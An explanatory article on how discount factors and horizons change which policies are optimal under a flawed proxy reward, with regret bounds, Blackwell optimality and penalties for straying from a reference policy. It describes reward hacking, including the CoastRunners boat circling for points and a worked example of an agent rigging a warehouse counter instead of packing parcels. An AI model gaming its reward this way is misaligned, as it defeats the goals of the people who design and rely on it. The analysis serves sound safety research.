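# Horizon length and discount factor in formal results on misspecified rewards

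## What are a discount factor, a horizon and a misspecified reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal, the reward. Designers write the reward to express what they want done, but it seldom captures everything they want. They also decide how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. The two decisions interact, since a flawed reward can make one behaviour optimal over a few steps and a different one optimal over a thousand. Mathematical work on this interaction has produced bounds on the loss an error in the reward can cause, a formal definition of a reward that is unsafe to optimise, an explanation of why too much optimisation can backfire, and theorems on whether optimal agents tend to seek power. Nearly all of this work uses one model, the Markov decision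 process.

### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent making a sequence of choices. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The process is called "Markov" because the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A distribution over starting states and a discount factor, written γ, complete the definition. When there are finitely many states and actions, the reward is a table with one number for each state-action pair.

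A policy, π, is the agent's rule of conduct. It gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, and a stationary policy does not change as time passes. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The return depends on chance in the environment and sometimes in the policy, so policies are compared by their expected return, J(π). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

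### Discounting and its two limits

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now; at γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90%. If the reward is 1 at every step, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which reward still counts. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, since rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. The effective horizon is also the average length of a run that ends with probability 1−γ after every step. If the rewards in such a run are not discounted, their expected total equals the discounted return.

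An infinite sum of rewards usually has no finite value. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) discusses three ways to deal with this, which are ending the run when the agent reaches a goal, discounting, and taking the average per step. The paper calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and proves that a plan can be optimal under discounted costs even if it circles forever and never reaches a reachable goal. Its concern is robotics, where costs such as time and energy do not shrink because they are incurred later, though it allows that discounting may be fine in financial markets. The discount factor γ is therefore sometimes a claim about what people value and sometimes just a convenient way to make a sum converge, and a theorem about γ will mean something different in each case.

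The simplest alternative to discounting is a finite horizon, where the agent acts for only H steps and every reward counts in full. The best action with one step left may differ from the best action in the same state with fifty steps left, so an optimal policy generally has to change with time. With discounting over an endless run, it does not have to change, because the agent faces the same problem from a given state whenever it gets there.

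At γ = 0, the agent picks the action with the largest immediate reward in the current state, regardless of where that action leads. An agent is myopic if it optimises with γ at or near 0 and far-sighted if it optimises with γ near 1.

At γ = 1, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have infinite return over an endless run, so the return cannot rank them. The usual fix is to rank policies by average reward, the long-run mean per step. Multiplying the discounted return by 1−γ gives the normalised return, which is on a per-step scale and approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. A finite number of wasted steps doesn't change the average reward, so a policy that idles for a million steps and then behaves perfectly can still be average-optimal, meaning that it has the highest possible average reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy meets a stricter standard,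 because it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every finite MDP has at least one such policy, but how close the discount factor must be to 1 depends on the MDP.

Discounting also needs a starting point to affect how policies are ranked. Suppose the start of an endless run has no lasting influence, and we average the discounted returns computed from each of its steps. Each reward is counted once at every delay, for a total weight of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The result is the average reward divided by 1−γ, so the ranking of policies is the same for every γ. In discounted theory, γ can affect the ranking because return is measured from a given starting state or distribution of starting states.

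### Why return is linear

Much of the theory becomes easier once one stops thinking about policies and thinks about what they visit. The occupancy measure of a policy, also called its visit counts, records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return then follows in one line, by grouping the rewards by where they arise instead of when:

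J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a)

This is a dot product of two lists of numbers, the visit counts and the reward table. It is linear, so doubling a reward entry doubles its contribution, and a policy whose visit counts lie halfway between those of two others has a return halfway between theirs. The identity also holds in other settings. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the version for a finite horizon, with a separate set of counts for each time step. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove it for both discounted and average reward.

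The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the smallest convex solid containing the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Finding an optimal policy means finding a point in this solid that lies farthest in the direction of the reward, which is a linear programming problem. Some corner always attains the maximum, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

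The position of γ in this picture matters for everything that follows. Zahavy and colleagues write out the constraints that define the solid, using normalised counts d, which are η multiplied by 1−γ and so add up to 1. For every state s, with d₀ for the starting distribution and P for the transition probabilities:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1−γ) d₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Visits to a state come partly from runs that start there and partly from earlier visits that lead there, and γ sets the weight of each. At γ = 0, only the starting term remains, so the starting distribution determines how often the agent visits each state, and the agent chooses only which action to take there. As γ approaches 1, the starting term shrinks to zero, and in the limit the constraint requires only that flow into each state equal flow out. The reward does not appear in the constraint, so changing γ changes the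 set of achievable occupancy measures but not the reward.

For example, suppose a policy starts in state A, which gives a reward of 3, and alternates forever between A and state B, which gives a reward of 1. The normalised share of visits to A is 1/(1+γ), which is 100% at γ = 0, two thirds at γ = 0.5, about 53% at γ = 0.9, and approaches half as γ approaches 1. The normalised return therefore falls from 3 to 2.33 to 2.05 and towards 2, even though the policy's behaviour and the rewards stay the same.

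Karwowski and colleagues build this separation into their definitions by working with an MDP that has no reward but keeps its discount factor, γ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) do the same in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Both papers therefore treat γ as part of the environment and compare rewards under the same γ. Designers may instead train with a discount factor that differs from their own, but the result then has to be judged by their own.

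Linearity limits which goals a reward table can express. Every reward table has a deterministic optimal policy, so no table can express a goal that only a randomising policy can meet. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of spreading visits as evenly as possible, in the sense of maximum entropy. The theory of misspecified rewards mostly sets such goals aside and makes the generous assumption that some table does express what the designers want.

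### True reward, proxy reward and regret

That ideal table is the true reward, R. The table the agent optimises is the proxy reward, R̃. Designers may have written the proxy by hand or fitted it to human feedback. Karwowski and colleagues point out that both methods are error-prone, because complex tasks are hard to specify in full and feedback data are hard to collect and interpret.

A proxy does harm when it ranks policies differently from the true reward in a way that affects the choice of policy. A numerical difference between the reward tables is not enough to make the proxy misspecified. Multiplying every entry of R by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged over an endless run. In a task that ends when the agent finishes, however, an added constant does matter, because a small bonus on every step gives the agent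 a reason to delay finishing.

Regret measures that harm. It is the true return lost compared with the best policy for the true reward:

regret(π) = max over all policies π′ of J_R(π′) − J_R(π)

The proxy does not appear in the formula and affects regret only through the choice of π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls the same quantity the "suboptimality gap". Regret has the same scale as the return, which grows with the effective horizon, so comparing regret across discount factors requires care. For example, a regret of 5 amounts to 0.5 per step at γ = 0.9 but only 0.05 per step at γ = 0.99.

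Skalse and colleagues use the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The true reward is a fast finish, and the proxy is the game score. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would track the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

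DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make learning easier, which had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. OpenAI's evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The agent scored higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way, so an ordinary finish is not optimal for the score, but nobody showed that that lagoon is the best place to circle. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that not every known case of reward hacking involves behaviour that is optimal for the proxy.

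### Four things called "horizon"

The discount factor is one, through the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). It belongs to the objective, and it fades the future out gradually.

Another is the length of an episode, the number of steps before a run ends and the environment resets. This is a hard cut-off that can be combined with any discount factor. In episodes of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.9, the last 900 steps have almost no weight when valued from the start, whereas in episodes of ten steps with γ = 1, every step counts in full. What happens at the reset also matters. Georgiev and colleagues compare a single trip to a goal with an endlessly repeated trip, in which the robot earns a bonus each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. The same policy is optimal for both only if the bonus lies in a certain range. If the bonus is too large, a shorter route with larger penalties can be optimal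 for the repeated trip because the robot collects the bonus more often. If it is too small, a loop that has small penalties and never reaches the goal can be optimal.

In discussions of AI progress, "time horizon" usually means the length of a task in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability, and put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR says that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.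 A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks on METR's definition, though they could form one very long episode in an MDP.

The last quantity is how far ahead a trained system actually plans. This is a property of the finished system, whereas γ is a property of the training objective, and nothing in the definitions makes the two agree. Training can stop at a policy that neglects delayed rewards that the objective counts. Skalse and colleagues call convergence to suboptimal policies a well-known issue in reinforcement learning. A system could also do well on a short-horizon objective by using planning that it learned in another part of its training. Only experiments on the system can determine how far ahead it plans.

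The theorems concern the discount factor γ and the episode length. No formula converts METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours, into a value of γ. A theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained system only to the extent that the system behaves close to optimally for its objective.

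## How can looking further ahead change what a flawed reward makes optimal?

An agent can gain from some reward errors only after a delay, so these errors change which policy is optimal only if the horizon is long enough. A small example shows the horizon at which the optimal policy changes.

### An exploit that takes time to set up

An agent packs parcels in a warehouse. The true reward at each step is the number of parcels it packs, and the proxy reward is the rise in a counter. If the agent works honestly, it packs one parcel per step and the counter rises by 1, so both rewards are 1 per step. The agent can also spend k steps rigging the counter, during which both rewards are 0 because it packs nothing and the counter doesn't move. After that, the counter rises by M per step forever while the agent still packs nothing, so the proxy reward is M per step and the true reward stays at 0.

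The proxy returns of the two policies are:

honest work: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

exploit: γᵏM + γᵏ⁺¹M + … = γᵏM/(1−γ)

Both contain the factor 1/(1−γ), so the exploit has the higher proxy return exactly when γᵏM > 1.

The optimal agent either starts rigging at once or never does. An agent that works for t steps and then starts rigging has a proxy return of [1 + γᵗ(γᵏM − 1)]/(1−γ). If γᵏM is above 1, this return is largest at t = 0, so rigging at once is optimal. If γᵏM is below 1, the return keeps growing with t towards the return of honest work, so never rigging is optimal.

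With M = 2, the threshold for γ is 0.5 when the set-up time k is 1, 0.933 when k = 10 and 0.993 when k = 100. The corresponding effective horizons are 2, 15 and 145 steps. For long set-ups, the threshold horizon is close to k/ln M, or about 1.44k when M = 2. Doubling the set-up time therefore roughly doubles the horizon at which the exploit becomes optimal.

An exploit can be optimal even when its set-up is longer than the effective horizon. If M is 100 instead of 2, an exploit with a ten-step set-up becomes optimal at γ = 0.631, where the effective horizon is less than three steps. If M is 1 or less, no discount factor below 1 makes the exploit optimal.

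A fixed horizon of H undiscounted steps gives a similar result. Honest work yields a total reward of H and the exploit yields M(H−k), so the exploit yields more when H exceeds kM/(M−1). For k = 10 and M = 2, this threshold is 20 steps.

### A bait that works on short horizons

Now suppose that the agent can also jam the scanner. Jamming immediately adds 2 to the counter, then permanently stops both the counter and the agent's packing. It has a proxy return of 2 at every discount factor and a true return of 0. Honest work has a higher proxy return when 1/(1−γ) exceeds 2, or when γ is above 0.5.

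With k = 10 and M = 2, the optimal agent takes the bait below γ = 0.5, works honestly between 0.5 and 0.933, and rigs the counter above 0.933. Some values, with proxy returns in the three middle columns:

| γ | Bait | Honest work | Exploit | Optimal for the proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.67 | under 0.01 | bait | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.19 | honest work | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 6.97 | honest work | 10 |
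| 0.95 | 2 | 20 | 23.95 | exploit | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 100 | 180.9 | exploit | 0 |

At γ = 0.4, the optimal policy under the proxy takes the bait. At 0.7 it is also optimal under the true reward, and at 0.95 it uses the exploit. Designers who lower γ to rule out the exploit therefore have to stop before the bait becomes optimal. Even in the middle range, where the two rewards share an optimal policy, they are not an unhackable pair, because some other changes of policy still raise the proxy return and lower the true one.

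Over a fixed horizon of 15 undiscounted steps, the optimal agent packs 14 parcels and jams the scanner on the last step, when jamming earns a reward of 2 instead of 1 and there is no future reward left to lose. The designers lose one parcel out of 15. Under discounting over an endless run, there is no last step, so the optimal agent jams the scanner either immediately or never.

### The true return jumps

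At γ = 0.933, honest work and the exploit tie, each with a proxy return of about 14.9. Just below this threshold, the proxy-optimal policy also earns the maximum true return, about 14.9. Just above it, the policy's true return is 0, so its regret is about 14.9. By contrast, as γ rises past 0.5, the true return increases from 0 to 2.

The optimal proxy return has no such jumps. It is the highest of three continuous curves, so only its slope changes abruptly where one curve overtakes another. Designers who plotted it against γ would see it stay level and then rise, with no break where the agent stops packing parcels. The same can happen in any MDP, because two policies tie on the proxy return at a threshold, and a tie by itself doesn't limit how much their true returns differ.

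People sometimes adjust γ only to make an algorithm work better, for example by reducing the variance of gradient estimates (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*). In the warehouse, changing γ from 0.93 to 0.94 for that kind of reason would also change the optimal policy from honest work to rigging.

A short horizon can also do harm when the reward contains no error, as in the endless circling that Georgiev and colleagues warn about. In their example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the direct route costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the end of the line at 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. The total cost of pushing is infinite without discounting, but with discounting it is 1/(1−γ), which is less than the discounted cost of the route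 for every γ between 0 and about 0.916. At that threshold the effective horizon is about 12 steps, more than twice the distance to the goal. The costs are correct here, but the discount factor doesn't match the designers' aims. In the warehouse example, by contrast, the designers judge the outcome with the same γ as the agent.

### Policies that drop out and come back

In the warehouse, each policy is optimal over a single range of discount factors, but in other problems a policy can be optimal over two separate ranges. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a fork in the road. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². This exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724, so the left branch is optimal both below and above that range.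 At γ = 0.5, the reward of 50 adds 25 to the return and the later loss subtracts only 12.5. As γ approaches 1, the two cancel out and the right branch's return approaches 0.

As the discount factor varies, the returns of two policies cross at most as many times as the difference between their expected rewards changes sign from step to step, by Descartes' rule of signs. For the exploit compared with honest work, the difference is −1 for ten steps and +1 at every step after that, so there can be only one threshold. For the right branch compared with the left, the differences are −10, +50 and −50, which allows two thresholds.

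There is no general limit on how many times the optimal policy can switch as the discount factor rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen discount factors, some MDP with only two actions has an optimal policy that switches at exactly those values. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its return is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. Because these rewards can take any value, they can be set so that the polynomial crosses 1 at each chosen discount factor. Six states are enough for switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

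If one of those actions is honest and the other is an exploit, the discount factors at which honest work is optimal form several separate ranges. Honest work could therefore be optimal at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95. The construction requires rewards that keep changing sign along the chain, so it does not apply to a proxy that gives a steady reward after a set-up period.

### Why the switching eventually stops

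In a finite MDP, the optimal policy switches only finitely many times as the discount factor approaches 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. David Blackwell proved this in 1962. The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik present it, uses the elementary fact that a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots.

Fix a deterministic policy. Let r be the list of rewards that it earns in each state, P its table of transition probabilities, and v the list of its returns from each state. The return from a state is the reward there plus γ times the expected return from the next state:

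v = r + γPv, or equivalently (I − γP)v = r

This is a system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule gives each entry of its solution as a ratio of two determinants. Each determinant is a polynomial in γ, so the return is a ratio of two polynomials, and so is the difference between the returns of two policies. That difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ.

A finite MDP also has finitely many deterministic policies and states, so the set of crossing points is finite. Above the largest one, the ranking of policies at each state doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as the discount factor approaches 1.

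In the warehouse example, the policies' proxy returns cross at three discount factors. Honest work overtakes the bait at 0.5, the exploit overtakes the bait at about 0.835, and the exploit overtakes honest work at 0.933. The crossing at 0.835 doesn't change the optimal policy, because honest work is better than both at that point. Above 0.933, the exploit of rigging the counter remains optimal, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy for the proxy, and raising the discount factor further does not correct the failure.

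Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, one action gives an immediate reward of 1 and is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards. The return of a second action rises to 1 at γ = 0.75 and then falls. The two actions tie at 0.75, so an algorithm could select the second, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75 rather than 0.5.

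### How close to 1 the last switch can lie

If designers knew the Blackwell discount factor for their proxy, they would know that extending the horizon beyond it could not bring out a new exploit. Without further assumptions, no value below 1 is high enough for every MDP. If the rigged counter rises by 1.001 per step instead of 2, the threshold for a ten-step set-up moves to 0.9999, an effective horizon of about 10,000 steps, and increments still closer to 1 raise the threshold further. Published bounds therefore limit how close together the values can be, by assuming that rewards are whole numbers with absolute value at most W and that transition probabilities are multiples of 1/D for some whole number D.

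Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a bound from the fact that the polynomial behind each crossing also has a root at γ = 1. Number theory gives a minimum distance between two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so a crossing below γ = 1 must be at least that far from 1. The resulting guarantee is extremely weak. For an MDP the size of the warehouse with k = 10 (12 states, W = 2 and D = 1), the formula guarantees only that the last switch comes before an effective horizon of roughly 10²²³ steps.

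*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) improved on this, but its bounds can still be exponentially close to 1. One of its methods also relied on a published theorem whose statement had left out a necessary condition. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, corrected that argument and found a much tighter general bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For n states, the effective horizon at the Blackwell discount factor is at most

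1 + 4W · Dⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the warehouse this comes to 13,729 steps. The last switch actually happens at about 15, so even the improved bound says little about an ordinary case. Using it as a safety margin would also be expensive, since the running time of the usual algorithms grows with the effective horizon.

Allamigeon and colleagues show that the threshold horizon can grow faster than any power of the number of states even when transitions are deterministic, where D is 1 and the factor Dⁿ⁻¹ disappears. For rewards of fixed size, their worst examples grow like exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for some constant c. The best upper bound grows like exp(c√n log n), with a different constant, and nobody has closed the gap.

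When transitions are random, the optimal policy can change at a much longer horizon, even with very few states. In an example from the same paper, an agent can wait and receive no reward, or give up some reward to make an attempt. The attempt succeeds only if n−1 transitions in a row go the right way, each with probability 1/D, and success brings a reward of 1 per step forever. With n = 7 states, D = 10 and 1 unit of reward given up per attempt, one attempt in a million succeeds. Waiting remains optimal until the effective horizon reaches about a million steps, and above that the agent should keep trying.

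Reversing the sign of every reward turns the long shot into a gamble that gives a reward of 1 at each attempt, with a one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss. The threshold is the same, but now agents with horizons below it act recklessly. Even an agent with an effective horizon of 100,000 steps would take the gamble every time.

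## How much true reward can an error in the reward cost as the horizon grows?

When the agent rigs the warehouse counter, its designers lose all the true reward, because the proxy reward is wrong by 2 per step from then on. If the errors are small in every state, a longer horizon can't turn them into a large loss per step. But designers can seldom check every state, and a longer horizon can give the agent a reason to seek out the states they missed.

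### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the true and proxy rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action. Then replacing one with the other changes any policy's return by at most ε/(1−γ), because return is linear in the reward and a policy's discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1−γ).

Let π* be an optimal policy for the true reward R and π̃ an optimal policy for the proxy R̃. The regret of π̃ splits into three parts:

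J_R(π*) − J_R(π̃) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̃(π*)] + [J_R̃(π*) − J_R̃(π̃)] + [J_R̃(π̃) − J_R(π̃)]

The outer brackets each compare the same policy under the two rewards, so neither exceeds ε/(1−γ). The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̃. Therefore:

regret(π̃) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

Only the middle bracket requires π̃ to be optimal. If training stops at a policy whose proxy return is δ below the maximum, the bound still holds with δ added.

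The bound grows with the effective horizon, but so does the return. Multiplying the bound by 1−γ gives a loss of at most 2ε per step at every discount factor. With ε = 0.01 and honest work earning 1 per step, the designers lose at most 0.2 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and at most 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, or 2% in both cases.

No general bound can be tighter. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0.98, and the proxy reward is 0.99 for both. Always taking the worse action is optimal for the proxy and loses 0.02 of true reward per step.

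The bound also limits how much the true return can jump when γ crosses a threshold. Two policies that tie at the threshold are both optimal for the proxy, so their true returns per step differ by at most 2ε. In the warehouse, ε is 2 and only 1 per step can be lost, so the bound allows a total loss. Rescaling the proxy and shifting it by a constant can lower the bound only to 1 per step, which still allows a total loss.

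The same loss per step can be a larger share of the available true reward when the horizon is longer. Suppose an agent has a single parcel to deliver, for a true reward of 1, and nothing happens afterwards. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 0.02 for each step of waiting. Waiting forever has a proxy return of 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99, so the agent with the longer horizon never delivers the parcel. Its regret is only 0.01 per step, well within the bound, but it loses all of the available true reward.

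The assumption that the error is small everywhere is also hard to meet. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### When the error is small only on average

Designers usually test a reward on data from some reference policy, such as human behaviour or an earlier version of the agent. This measures the average error over the states that policy visits, which can be small even if the error in a rarely visited state is large.

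In the warehouse with a five-step set-up, where the rigged counter rises by 2 per step, the exploit is optimal for the proxy once γ exceeds 0.871, an effective horizon of about eight steps. Suppose the agent can start rigging only at the beginning of a run, and that each of the five steps is a separate choice. The reference policy takes each step with probability 0.1, and otherwise packs parcels for the rest of the run. It therefore completes the set-up with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 runs. Designers who recorded 10,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of never seeing a rigged counter.

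At γ = 0.9, the average error over the reference policy's visits is about 0.000012. If the error were that size in every state, the designers would lose at most 0.000024 of true reward per step, but the proxy-optimal policy loses 1 per step.

To repair the bound, one has to account for how much more often the optimised policy visits a state than the reference policy does. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define a policy's concentrability coefficient C as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between its normalised visit counts and their frequency in the data. The average error under a policy is at most C times the average error in the data, so:

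regret per step ≤ (C of π* + C of π̃) × average error in the data

C is about 1.1 for honest work and 100,000 for the exploit. With the exploit's value, the bound becomes 1.18 per step, slightly more than the actual loss.

The horizon determines which exploits are worth setting up. An exploit that takes k separate choices to set up has C = 10ᵏ. The longest set-up that is worthwhile under the proxy is 6 steps at γ = 0.9 and 68 steps at γ = 0.99, so the largest relevant C rises from 10⁶ to 10⁶⁸. No dataset would contain an example of the 68-step exploit. C grows this much only if the exploit requires a chain of unlikely choices. If the reference policy often completed the set-up by accident, the error would appear in the data at any horizon.

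Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on the data guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. In the warehouse, an average error far below one in 100,000 would rule out a serious mistake about the rigged counter, but a total loss is possible at any given average error if enough steps are added to the set-up.

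Offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, has a more encouraging result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that requires the data to cover only an optimal policy. The number of samples sufficient for learning is proportional to that policy's C and to the square of the horizon. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that produced the data. In the warehouse, the data cover honest work very well, so an agent could learn honest work safely if it avoided actions that the data rarely contain instead of simply maximising the proxy.

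Exponential growth with the horizon can also appear when the reward is correct. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a lower bound of order (d/2)ᴴ on the number of samples needed to estimate a policy's value in a hard case, where d is the number of features describing each state-action pair and H is the planning horizon.

### Keeping the agent close to the data

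If the danger lies in rarely visited states, designers can penalise the agent for straying from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues work out how large the penalty should be. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call the proxy hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition differs from Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable pairs because it concerns the outcome of full optimisation and uses a particular policy as the baseline.

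The warehouse proxy meets both conditions. At γ = 0.9, its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is 0.999. Optimising it reduces the true return from 0.99 per step to zero.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true return. Let ΔR and ΔR̃ be the changes in normalised true and proxy return when π replaces the reference policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then:

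ΔR/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ΔR̃/σ̃ − √((1−r²) · χ²)]

χ² measures how far the visit counts of π are from those of the reference policy. It is the average of d_π/d_ref − 1 over the states and actions that π visits, where d is the normalised visit counts. It is large when π often visits states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits. The theorem requires that π take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state. The discount factor appears only through the visit counts and the normalised returns.

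In the proof, the error is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and it has variance 1−r² under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much this error can grow when the visit counts change.

Multiplying the bracket by σ̃ gives an objective that designers can optimise, namely the gain in proxy return minus a penalty of σ̃√((1−r²)χ²). In the warehouse at γ = 0.9, the exploit gains 0.19 per step over the reference policy, but its penalty is 1.25. Always working honestly gains only 0.011, with a penalty of 0.0007. The objective therefore favours honest work, and the theorem guarantees that honest work improves the true return. In other environments, there may be no policy with a positive lower bound, even when some policy would improve both rewards.

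The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's judgements, compares actions instead of visit counts. At each step, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the agent's probability distribution over actions differs from the reference policy's. Taking a rigging step that the reference policy takes with probability 0.1 adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty. After five such steps the penalty stops growing, while the rigged counter keeps rising.

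| γ | Exploit's gain in proxy return per step | KL penalty on actions, per step | KL penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 11.5 |

To make the exploit score worse than the reference policy, designers must multiply the action penalty by at least 0.2 at γ = 0.9, by 8 at γ = 0.99 and by 86 at γ = 0.999. For the penalty on visit counts, the required multipliers are only 0.02, 0.08 and 0.09. An action penalty that is large enough over ten steps can therefore be too small over a hundred.

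Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true return. Their construction uses a discount factor close to 1. In a good state, the reference policy leaves for a bad state with probability 1−γ per step, and the harmful policy leaves with probability 2(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 these are 1% and 2%, so the two policies choose almost the same actions. But the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to about a third. A difference in visits remains as γ approaches 1, even though the difference in action probabilities shrinks to zero.

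For a chatbot trained to give one response to each prompt, the two penalties are the same, because the whole response counts as a single action and γ is effectively 0. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ once developers trained agents over several turns of conversation or with tools.

They also tested the penalties in simulations. In one, the task was to give insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses at each step barely changed the action probabilities but let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. On a scale where higher is better, the reference policy had a true return of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty gave −599. The best action penalty gave −73.4, slightly worse than the reference policy, and the χ² penalty on visits to states and actions gave −47.6. In a traffic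 simulation, the χ² versions of the action and visit penalties were much closer, at −1.29 and −1.15. Each penalty's result uses the weight that gave the highest true return, which designers couldn't identify without the true reward. The simulations compared penalties rather than discount factors, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how it scales with the horizon.

### When means become ends

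Some reward errors have a systematic cause. A person with a goal also values the steps towards it, and may reward those steps as if they were valuable in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how large the resulting loss of true reward can be when the objective is average reward.

Their definition uses the optimal relative value V* of a state, which is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average if the agent starts there and acts optimally. A proxy conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

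(1−β)R + βV*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation.

The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the goal a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability p at each step. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. With M = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the best policy always tries to move to the next state and earns about 9.8 per step on average. The worst policy stays in the instrumental state and earns −1 per step.

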